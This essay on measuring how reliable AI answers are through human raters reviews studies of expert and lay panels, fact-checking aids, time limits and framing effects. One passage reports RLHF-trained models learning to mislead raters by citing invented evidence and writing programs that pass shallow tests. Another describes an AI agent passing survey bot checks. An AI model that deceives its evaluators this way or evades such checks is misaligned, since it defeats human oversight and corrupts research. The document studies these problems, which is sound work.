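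False alarms matter more as models improve, because more of the answers raters see are correct. If a model errs in 2% of its answers, and raters catch 80% of the errors but also reject 5% of the correct answers, they will report an error rate of 6.5%, and about three quarters of the answers they reject will be correct.

### What lay readers miss

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a website where doctors reply to the public and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians then sorted the model's answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

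Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers as invalid and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. If these rates held, a model that gave only high-accuracy answers would get a reported error rate of 5%, and one that gave only low-accuracy answers would get 13%. Average trust on a five-point scale was 4.26 for the high-accuracy answers and 4.06 for the low-accuracy ones. The doctors' answers scored lowest, with 19% rejected and an average trust of 3.85. Participants also found them harder to understand, so they may have been rewarding clarity.

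The detection rate would probably be higher for plain falsehoods. An answer could be in the low-accuracy group because three physicians rated its accuracy "maybe" and one rated it "yes", so some of these answers contained nothing a physician had called wrong. The participants also only imagined being the patient.

A comparison with models from 2025 gives a more mixed picture. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, took 30 questions from a medical forum and got one answer to each from three models. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers, in random order and without knowing which model had written which. These are the average ratings from 1 to 5:

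| Raters and quality | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians' ratings of the models differed by half a point on accuracy and by more than a point on completeness. Lay people's trust hardly differed between models, but they saw clear differences in how far an answer told them what to do, and ranked the models in the same order as the physicians did. They ranked the models in the reverse order on ease of understanding. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that lay people found all the models about equally good, but their figures support this only for trust. Averaging the three lay ratings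 for each model gives 4.06, 3.94 and 3.89, which obscures the differences on the other two ratings.

The study had only five physicians and 30 questions. Agreement within each panel was only about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect, and it took ten lay people to match the agreement of five physicians. The lay raters averaged about 25 years old, and all had or were studying for a degree. The two panels also graded different qualities, so the physicians may have separated the models because they knew more or because accuracy is easier to grade than trustworthiness.

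No one checked the physicians either. They flagged an invented fact once in 450 ratings. Either the models invented almost nothing (a low *e*) or the physicians missed what the models invented (a low *d*), and a count of reports cannot distinguish the two.

Translation researchers met this problem before chatbots became common. In 2020, an annual competition for translation software ranked its entries using ratings from crowdworkers, researchers and translators. For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) then had professional translators mark every error in the same texts. For Chinese to English, the competition's ranking correlated negatively with the professionals'. But the method differed as well as the raters, because the competition's crowdworkers had judged each text against a reference translation, while the professionals worked from the Chinese original.

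Freitag and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which new crowdworkers and other professionals used the same scale from 0 to 6. The researchers had mixed several human translations in with the software's, and the table shows where these ranked. Each language pair had ten translations, though the competition had rated only nine for Chinese to English.

| Human translation | Competition | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors |
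|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English, A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Both groups of professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers did not. The crowdworkers' average scores for the ten German texts spanned only 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. The paraphrase kept the meaning of the original but moved far from its wording, and Freitag and colleagues think untrained raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. Experts may also undervalue paraphrases, since the panel that ranked this one tenth in the competition consisted of researchers and translators.

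*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier study of 11 languages in which crowdworkers rated machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little. The suggested reason is that they missed the subtler faults. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowdworkers rating summaries gave 4 more often than any other score on every criterion. Their agreement with experts on consistency was −0.35, where 0 is what chance would produce, compared with 0.65 for a language model.

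### Experts and survivors of abuse

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots answer questions from people whose partners use phones, trackers or shared accounts to watch or harass them. The lay raters knew this situation at first hand. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two chatbots for victims of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. Two researchers judged the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, consulting about three authoritative sources per question. They found many errors that sound like sensible advice. In 21 cases, for example, a system recommended a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's internet address, against threats such as spyware already on the phone.

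The researchers then asked 114 survivors to rate five answers each on how confident they would be about following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. The survivors' ratings did not differ detectably between answers the experts considered perfect and answers in which they had found a fault.

This is weaker evidence of missed errors than it seems. Only 22 answers were perfect, and they received about 70 ratings, too few to rule out a moderate difference from the ratings of the other answers. Survivors also rated whether they could act on the advice, not whether it was correct, so someone could give a high rating to advice to install a VPN even if the VPN wouldn't help them.

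The scores for individual systems are more worrying. On average, survivors rated Aimee highest for confidence and lowest for difficulty, but the experts judged 74% of its answers unsafe, the largest share for any system. GPT-4o had the lowest share, at 54%. The difference in confidence between these two was not statistically significant, and the experts assessed GPT-4o on 139 questions but Aimee on only 43. Even so, an organisation that chose a chatbot by survivors' confidence alone could well have picked the one with the highest share of unsafe answers.

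Survivors also knew things that an expert could not find in a source. Fear of making the abuse worse came up 72 times in their comments. One participant said that getting her own phone plan would be hard while her spouse paid the bills, and could start an argument about why she wanted one. For this reason, Prakash and colleagues did not have the experts rate whether people could act on the advice.

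### When experts disagree or err

Experts are a poor substitute for ground truth when their field has no settled answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers about mental health using the same instructions. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight qualities, lower than within either of Afolabi and colleagues' panels, although the panels' figures are for averages over several raters. Some psychiatrists consistently marked higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. When asked for reasons, each described a coherent clinical philosophy that explained their marks. Their average mark is therefore a compromise between schools of thought, and it will change if a fourth psychiatrist joins.

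How well experts agree also depends on what they judge. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three communication experts rate supportive conversations. Agreement was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice, which anyone can find in the text, but 0.29 on whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings. These were ratings of empathy, but experts also seem likely to agree more on whether a cited trial exists than on whether an answer is reliable.

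Even people who know a subject as well as anyone can miss errors. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, ten scientists judged answers about papers they had written. They found many faults unaided, but a checklist of error types appeared to help them spot others, especially invented details and wrong citations. Two scientists mentioned missing references without prompting, and three did so when using the checklist.

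Physicians can also be biased against a source. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew which answers came from the model rated them lower than the doctors' answers, while physicians who did not know rated the two alike. The two groups were different people, so knowing the source may not explain the whole difference.

Expert standards can drift as well. The two researchers in the abuse study first rated 30 answers separately to check that they agreed. Both rated all 30 completely accurate, so their agreement on accuracy was perfect. But in the full evaluation, they rated at least 44% of each system's answers less than completely accurate. A random set of 30 would almost certainly include some such answers, so either the trial set was unusual or the experts became stricter later. Either way, the perfect agreement does not show that they would have agreed about an inaccurate answer.

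The findings above concern actual experts, but many studies recruit raters online and rely on their self-reported skills. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) tested how far such reports can be trusted, using a task with correct answers. Participants read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant a group, one specific person or nobody in particular. The 41 crowdworkers who had listed skills in "English language" were right 68.5% of the time, and the 25 who had not were right 69.0%. Seven university students, whom Hartmann had picked for their performance in linguistics classes, were right 80.8% of the time, although English was not their first language. With so few students, their lead was not statistically significant.

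Hartmann suspects that crowdworkers did not take "English language" to mean linguistics. If so, the result is about a badly worded category rather than expertise in general. But a researcher who filters raters by such a category has the same problem, whatever its cause.

The results also show how high false alarm rates can get. If crowdworkers who are right 69% of the time graded a model on this task and rejected every answer that differed from their own, they would reject about 31% of its correct answers. The best model in the study, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. If its mistakes were unrelated to the crowdworkers' mistakes, they would report errors in about a third of its answers, six times the true rate.

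### When lay users are the right raters

Lay raters are still suitable when the aim is to measure perceived reliability. If a hospital wants to know whether patients will trust a chatbot, a panel of doctors would give the wrong answer, even if their verdicts were accurate. The raters need to resemble the people who will use the system, including in what they know.

In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared transcripts from two medical chatbots on three occasions. Verity declined to prescribe medication, while Max gave the kind of prescription that many participants expected from a doctor. Overall, 54% preferred Max, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But preferences differed greatly by education, with more educated participants tending to prefer Verity and less educated participants tending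 to prefer Max. A panel of students and graduates, like the lay panel of Afolabi and colleagues, would probably have chosen Verity and missed the views of many of the chatbot's users.

Average lay ratings can also carry some information about quality. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a paper on emotional support, lay raters agreed poorly with one another on three qualities, at 0.08 to 0.27. But their averages agreed with the experts' averages at 0.41 to 0.53, probably because averaging cancelled out much of the random variation.

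### Testing what raters know

The safest way to find out whether raters know a subject is to test them on it before the study. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) required its 19 undergraduate raters to pass a placement test in mathematics and English reading before they judged a model's answers to competition-style problems. A subject test is easy to run, and a suitable one often already exists. But it measures the ability to solve problems, which is a somewhat different skill from spotting a flaw in someone else's fluent solution.

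A closer test uses the task itself. The researchers prepare, say, 40 answers on the subject of the study, 20 of which contain an error they have confirmed from evidence. Each candidate marks the answers as right or wrong, and the researchers use the marks to estimate *d*, the share of wrong answers the candidate rejects, and *f*, the share of right answers the candidate rejects. They need both because someone who rejects everything catches every error. A convenient score is *d* − *f*, which is 0 for a person who guesses, approves everything or rejects everything, and 1 for a perfect rater.

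A test with 20 errors is too short to rank good raters, but long enough to exclude people who do little better than chance. A candidate who catches 16 of the 20 has an estimated detection rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The panel's pooled results also give a usable estimate of the share of errors it misses, which researchers should publish next to the ratings. If the study compares models, the test should include enough errors from each model to estimate separate detection rates, because a difference between those rates can reverse the models' ranking.

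If raters are chosen by a test, the main study needs new answers, because some people pass partly by luck and their test scores overstate how well they will do later. Hartmann selected raters after seeing their results, dropping those who did worse than chance on comments that made sense only in context and keeping the more accurate half of the rest. The 20 who remained averaged 78.5%. Selecting raters this way can show what a better panel might have achieved, but part of any gain may be luck.

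When the relevant knowledge is personal experience, researchers can ask people to describe it. Prakash and colleagues asked 1,133 people open questions about bad experiences with technology and who had been responsible. The questions did not mention abuse by a partner, so nobody could qualify by ticking the expected box. The researchers identified 141 survivors from the descriptions and invited them to take part.

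Even tested raters will see answers outside their knowledge, and the form should let them say so. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical chatbot answers, lets raters answer that they cannot judge a passage's accuracy without further research. On an ordinary Likert scale, they would have to guess or tick the neutral box, which would count as a middling opinion of the model. Researchers should report how often raters choose the "cannot judge" option for each model, because leaving those answers out could favour a model whose errors are in obscure subjects.

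### Matching the panel to the claim

Selecting raters with a knowledge test makes a panel better for some purposes and worse for others, so researchers have to choose raters based on the claim they want to make.

| Claim | Suitable raters |
|---|---|
| Users feel they can rely on the model | People who resemble the users in education and experience, with no knowledge test |
| Users can act on the advice | People who are or have been in the situation |
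| Users notice when the model is wrong | The same kinds of people, rating answers whose errors the researchers already know |
| The answers are accurate | Several specialists who have passed a test on the subject, with their disagreements reported |
| One model makes fewer errors than another | Specialists whose detection rate the researchers have measured separately for each model |

A study that makes claims about both accuracy and trust needs two panels, and both should rate the same answers on at least one identical question. If the lay people in Afolabi and colleagues' study had also rated medical accuracy, and the physicians had also rated trustworthiness, the results would have shown how much of the difference between the panels came from knowledge and how much from the wording of the form.

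## Getting raters to check what they rate

A pharmacist who has passed every knowledge test can still approve the ibuprofen answer that cites an invented trial if they don't look the trial up. Raters' knowledge limits which errors they can recognise, but how many they find also depends on how many claims they check.

Suppose a rater checks a quarter of all claims, and finds 90% of the errors in the claims they check and 20% of the errors in the claims they only read. If errors are spread evenly, the rater finds 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 20%, or 37.5%, of all errors. Catching every error in the checked claims would raise this to only 40%, while getting the rater to check half the claims would raise it to 55%.

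Checking facts takes much longer than judging fluency. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers checked single sentences from Gemini's answers, using web searches where needed, and completed about 25 an hour. At that pace, participants in the SHS study could have checked about six sentences in their fifteen minutes with the model, if they had done nothing else.

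Most raters therefore take shortcuts. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s for settling for something good enough, and survey researchers use it for giving an acceptable answer with little effort. A rater who reads a clear answer, notices nothing odd and ticks "agree" is not necessarily lazy or dishonest, since most forms ask for no more than that. But the resulting errors are unlikely to average out, because a fluent answer gives nearly every rater the same reason to stop checking.

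### Help with checking

Researchers can make checking easier by giving raters the evidence or another model's verdict. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit. The claims came from a game in which people used Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool the reader.

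One group saw only the claims and was right 59% of the time. A second group also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia and reached 73%. A third saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5 generated from the same paragraphs, with a verdict on whether the claim was true. This group reached 74% and took 1.0 minutes per claim, compared with 2.5 for the group with the paragraphs. The fourth group saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it, and the fifth saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

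The averages hide what happened when the model was wrong, as it was for 22% of the claims:

| What participants saw | Accuracy where the single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and single explanation | 87% | 43% |

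People shown a wrong explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they do not seem to have become suspicious. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. Adding the paragraphs didn't reliably help, although people spent time reading them. The groups were small, and each participant in the third group saw only four or five wrong explanations, so the 35% is imprecise. The gap between 35% and 54% is still large enough to take seriously.

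GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and a better model would change the comparison. If people kept the accuracy rates in the table, explanations would give higher average accuracy than paragraphs whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the averages would be 84% with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. But people shown explanations would still accept about two thirds of the model's mistakes, and those mistakes matter most in a study of reliability.

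Later experiments have found the same pattern with newer models, though none used a current one. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. The researchers planted errors so that, on average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Depending on their group, participants could open the full article, three retrieved passages or an explanation by a language model. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

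| Help available | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Error rate participants reported | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 28.5% | 46 |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 35.3% | 33 |
| Model's explanation | 41% | 2% | 13.5% | 25 |

The groups were similar in overall accuracy (81–86%) and confidence, but one group judged the same answers to contain more than twice as many errors as another group did. The group with the full article came close to the true error rate of 30% only because its missed errors and false alarms nearly cancelled out. People who saw explanations also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the group with the article did (5.4 versus 4.1 on a seven-point scale).

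The explanations were one-sided, which probably enlarged the effect. Irons and colleagues told the explaining model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct.

Jain and colleagues built their assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, to check facts rather than defend them. They tested it on the 280 sentences where its confidence in its verdict was lowest. Showing raters only its search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 67% to 73%, without lowering it on sentences the assistant had judged wrongly. When raters also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they did better where it was right but clearly worse where it was wrong, so the overall gain was not statistically significant.

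AI help does not always do harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of it raised accuracy by 17 points on items the AI got right and had no significant effect on items it got wrong. In *CANDY* (2025), people judging Chinese claims with GPT-4o's help scored 79–85%, depending on their education, while GPT-4o alone scored 78% on claims from before its training cut-off. Even so, researchers who want the raters' own judgment should show them passages without a verdict, because a verdict makes the score partly a measure of the model that gave it.

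### Persuasive answers and short time limits

Training can also make a model's answers harder to check. Many developers train models on human feedback. They collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model to score well with the second. If raters reward answers that only look right, training can favour such answers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies this to invented references, noting that only checking distinguishes a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced, and that such training skips this laborious step.

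Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this kind of training affected raters. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct, after reading a small model's choice and argument. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it. Both panels judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one built from general chatbot preferences and one built for the task.

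| Task | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the models were trained, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, though the share of correct outputs barely changed. The raters had not become careless, since the freelancers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models cited invented evidence more convincingly, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests students had time to write.

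Researchers dispute how far ordinary training causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that, during training, the software had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models had not seen the texts at all. The model therefore had little to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full texts, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the general reward, and lacked the computing time to separate the effects of all the changes.

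Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. That fairly describes many rating panels, but their paper had not mentioned the cuts, and a developer would normally try to avoid them. The training result is therefore weak evidence about commercial models. The result about raters is stronger, because the critics did not repeat the human study and its raters had the full texts. With the same time limit and similar effort, the freelancers rejected 53–59% of one model's wrong answers but only 30–35% of another's. A panel comparing those two models would have preferred the second, though it was no more accurate.

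### Time, search, units, pay and session length

A time limit keeps costs predictable and can make a study more lifelike, since few users spend ten minutes on a chatbot's answer. But it also limits what raters can find. The texts in Wen and colleagues' study averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read. In the three minutes they were given, the freelancers could only search for relevant passages. Removing the limit does not guarantee careful work, though. Si and colleagues' study had no limit, and time spent and accuracy were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.10). To support a claim about accuracy, it seems best to set no limit, or one that a pilot group rarely reaches. Researchers studying everyday impressions can let people stop when they like and record how long they take.

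Access to evidence matters at least as much, and small differences in convenience can change how many people use it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people clicked on links to sources only 10–28% of the time. In its own experiment, 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims and could open each of two evidence documents in the same window with one click. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Among people who got no written explanation from the AI, 83% opened everything, compared with 55–57% of those who got one. Participants also had good reasons to look, because they had learned that the evidence was reasonably reliable and that their job was to decide whether to use the AI's verdict.

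Putting evidence one click away helps raters detect more errors, but it doesn't show what users would do on their own. Banning searches is realistic for users who never check, but raters can then find only errors they already know about or that the answer itself reveals. Open web search is closer to real life, but many search engines now show an AI-written answer above the links, so a rater who is told to search may end up reading another model's answer.

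Researchers must also decide whether raters judge whole answers or single claims. Jain and colleagues had raters judge single sentences, shown alongside the full response, because the truth about a sentence was easier to establish than the truth about a response. Judging each claim separately also stops raters from skipping the dull ones. In Irons and colleagues' study, people were less accurate on lists and summaries than on simple facts such as a study's location, and the type of help affected accuracy only on lists and summaries. This suggests that splitting complex answers would help, although the researchers did not test it.

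Raters who check an answer claim by claim may miss contradictions between sentences or an important omission, and users form an impression of the answer as a whole. The error rate also depends heavily on whether it is counted per claim or per answer. If 5% of sentences are wrong, independently of one another, about 40% of ten-sentence answers contain at least one error. A report should state which of these rates it gives.

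Pay per item rewards speed, because a rater who halves the time per answer doubles their hourly wage. Hourly pay removes that incentive but doesn't give raters a reason to be accurate. Jain and colleagues offered double pay to raters who got at least 80% right. On the 280 difficult sentences, accuracy without AI help was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sentences that the AI had misjudged, accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, but the increase was only just statistically significant. Wen and colleagues also paid more for correct judgments, but their raters still approved most of the later model's wrong answers to questions.

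Studies of perceived reliability shouldn't offer bonuses for accuracy, because raters would start looking for the errors the researchers had in mind. But an unpaid user may have a much stronger reason to check an answer than any bonus could provide. The woman with the blood-pressure tablets has her own health at stake, whereas the participants who judged facts about wildlife had nothing to lose.

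Longer sessions give raters more practice but also tire them. Over several rounds of Jain and colleagues' study, the average accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75% to 83%, probably because of practice, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. Once raters had improved, evidence alone no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the assistant's full output with its confidence lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74% to 70%. Practised raters are therefore better at finding errors but less like first-time users. Researchers can limit the effects of practice, fatigue and drifting standards by keeping sessions to about an hour and giving each rater the models' answers in random order.

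Thorough checking is affordable on a small scale. Having three raters check every sentence in 100 ten-sentence answers would take 120 hours of work if each rater checked 25 sentences an hour. At $12 an hour, the rate Irons and colleagues paid, this would cost about $1,440 before fees. To learn both what users think and what a check would reveal, researchers can ask for one rating after a normal reading and another after the rater has seen the evidence. The first rating may influence the second, but the change still gives some idea of how much the first depended on not checking.

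### Tests for inattention

An attention check is a question with a required answer, such as an instruction to tick "disagree". It catches people who tick boxes without reading the form. Warren and colleagues excluded 22 people who had failed more than one attention or memory check. But a rater who reads every item carefully can pass without opening a source. A question about a detail that appears only in the source is a better test of whether raters check it, though raters can also infer from the question that the researchers expect them to look.

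Timing and click logs give more direct evidence of whether raters checked. Irons and colleagues dropped a participant's answers about an article if the participant had not opened enough of the supporting information or had finished all five judgments in under 30 seconds. They replaced anyone whose answers were dropped for two or more articles. Such rules remove people who clearly did not check, but a rater may open a document without reading it, or take a long time because they stepped away. A quick answer is not always careless either, since a specialist may recognise an error immediately. The freelancers who used their full three minutes would have passed any reasonable time test, yet they approved most of the trained model's wrong answers.

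Excluding raters also changes whom the results describe. The detection rates in the Irons study apply only to people who opened the evidence. A company that wants to know how many of its users would notice an error must keep the people who didn't open the evidence, because many of its users won't look either. It should exclude only those who paid no attention to the task, and report the results with and without them.

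Straight-lining, or ticking the same box for every item on a form, is easy to count, but only a balanced form such as the SHS distinguishes it from sincere approval. Counting it also misses raters who vary their answers slightly while reporting one vague impression. None of these tools measures a rater's detection rate, which requires a test with known errors.

### Raters who use AI

Some raters pass the work to a chatbot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes participants who use language models for advice, for translation or to do the whole task. When raters are counting errors, this may even raise average accuracy. Jain and colleagues' AI checker was right about 88% of the sentences, compared with 75% for people. But ten raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to share its mistakes,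 so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In a study of perceived reliability, their scores no longer measure what people think.

Fully automated raters are technically possible. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of data quality checks across 6,000 trials. The checks included logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. The study did not measure how many such agents are taking part in surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood overstated the danger and conflated separate risks. One of these critics works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. The journal they submitted the reply to rejected it.

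The limited evidence suggests that automated raters were still rare on Prolific in 2026. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a comparison in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based attention check, while AI agents passed in 17% of 240 runs. Almost none of the participants had the kind of internet address typical of agents running on servers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* likewise reports a study that concluded "not yet", and notes that two of the study's authors work for Prolific. The results may not apply to other platforms, and agents may soon handle video better.

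People are harder to screen out than bots. A person who pastes each question into a chatbot passes the video check and has an ordinary internet address. Some apparent bots are also people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a researcher, Litman, who found online groups where people traded methods for getting into paid surveys and bought and sold worker accounts. Many understood little English, so their ratings of an English answer would be close to worthless whether or not they used AI.

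*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends telling participants clearly whether they may use AI, asking about their use of it, recording keystrokes and including attention checks that need a written answer. Keystroke records reveal pasted text, and suspected AI answers to simple checks tend to be longer and more detailed than people's. When asked directly, some AI agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for humans. AI-text detection software is a poor substitute for these measures, particularly for short answers.

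These measures work less well on a form with only tick boxes, because there is no typing to record. Requiring a written reason for a few ratings partly solves this, but a rater can still read a chatbot's verdict on a phone and type it out. Supervised sessions are the surest protection for a small specialist panel. With a large online panel, researchers can also give the same questions to several popular chatbots and look for raters whose mistakes closely match those of one chatbot. A match justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the rater used a chatbot, because people and chatbots tend to miss some of the same errors.

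## Controlling how answers and their source are presented

Even raters who do their own work and check a fair share of the claims are influenced by how an answer is presented. The woman in the ibuprofen example read three clear paragraphs with a citation. She might have given the same advice a lower rating if it had begun with "I'm not certain, but", if a label had attributed it to a chatbot she distrusted, or if the researchers had told her they were studying invented references. These framing effects can come from the style of the answer, what raters believe about its source, or what the task leads them to expect.

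### Confident and cautious answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously, as if they did not know the topic. Other instructions were to use complex or very simple language, and a baseline had no such instruction.

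This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers marked errors with a yes or no and was told to look facts up. Another group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third scored how assertive and complex each answer was. None of the groups saw the hidden instructions.

Telling a model to sound confident may also change how many mistakes it makes. Hosking and colleagues annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

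| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' verdict | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors in three times as many cautious answers as assertive ones, while the researchers found errors in half as many cautious answers as assertive ones. If the researchers were right and the crowdworkers flagged no correct answers, the crowdworkers detected about 57% of the cautious answers that contained errors and 9% of the assertive ones. At those rates, an assertive model could make six times as many errors as a cautious one without crowdworkers finding more errors in its answers.

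The main weakness is that the researchers acted as their own experts. They knew the hypothesis, could usually recognise assertive answers by their tone, and may have checked such answers more closely. They acknowledge that their verdicts were not strictly unbiased. Outside specialists who did not know the hypothesis would have given a better estimate.

The numbers are also small. Judging from the percentages, the researchers found errors in 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be chance. The gap between the two sets of verdicts, about 5 percentage points for cautious answers and 22 for assertive ones, is stronger evidence. Chance alone would rarely produce that 17-point difference, but the true difference could be anywhere from a few points to about 30.

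The cautious instruction also changed the content of the answers. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. A cleaner test would change only the tone of finished answers.

Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, and complexity at 0.53. These correlations do not show whether a confident tone raises the score or whether good answers sound more confident. Llama 2, a model trained on human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that such training makes models more assertive, but the models differed in other ways too.

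### A bad impression spreads

Earlier in the study, Hosking and colleagues checked whether crowdworkers were paying attention by sometimes showing them an answer to a different request. They rated the mismatched answer below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time.

But they also marked mismatched answers as factually wrong more often, although the form told them to judge facts regardless of the request. They reported more self-contradictions too, even though these don't depend on the request either. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse.

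This is a halo effect, and the evidence for it is better than in the PT-LLM-8 data. The mismatched answers came from the same models as the others, so they should have contained about as many factual errors. The result also shows that raters can easily pass an attention check and still let one judgment affect another. Hosking and colleagues suggest more precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators as partial remedies.

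### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 US adults eight factual questions each. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI system called Theta. The answer was either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources, and each participant saw all eight combinations once. For each question, participants gave their own answer and rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta's answer was justified.

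| What participants saw | Agreed with correct answer | Agreed with wrong answer | Justification score, correct answer | Justification score, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

When people saw no explanation or sources, they agreed more with wrong answers than with correct ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

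Explanations raised the justification score by 2.9 points for correct answers and 2.7 for wrong ones. A wrong answer with an explanation scored almost three points higher than a correct answer without one. Explanations also add content, so the increase is not purely an effect of style, but the added content hardly helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

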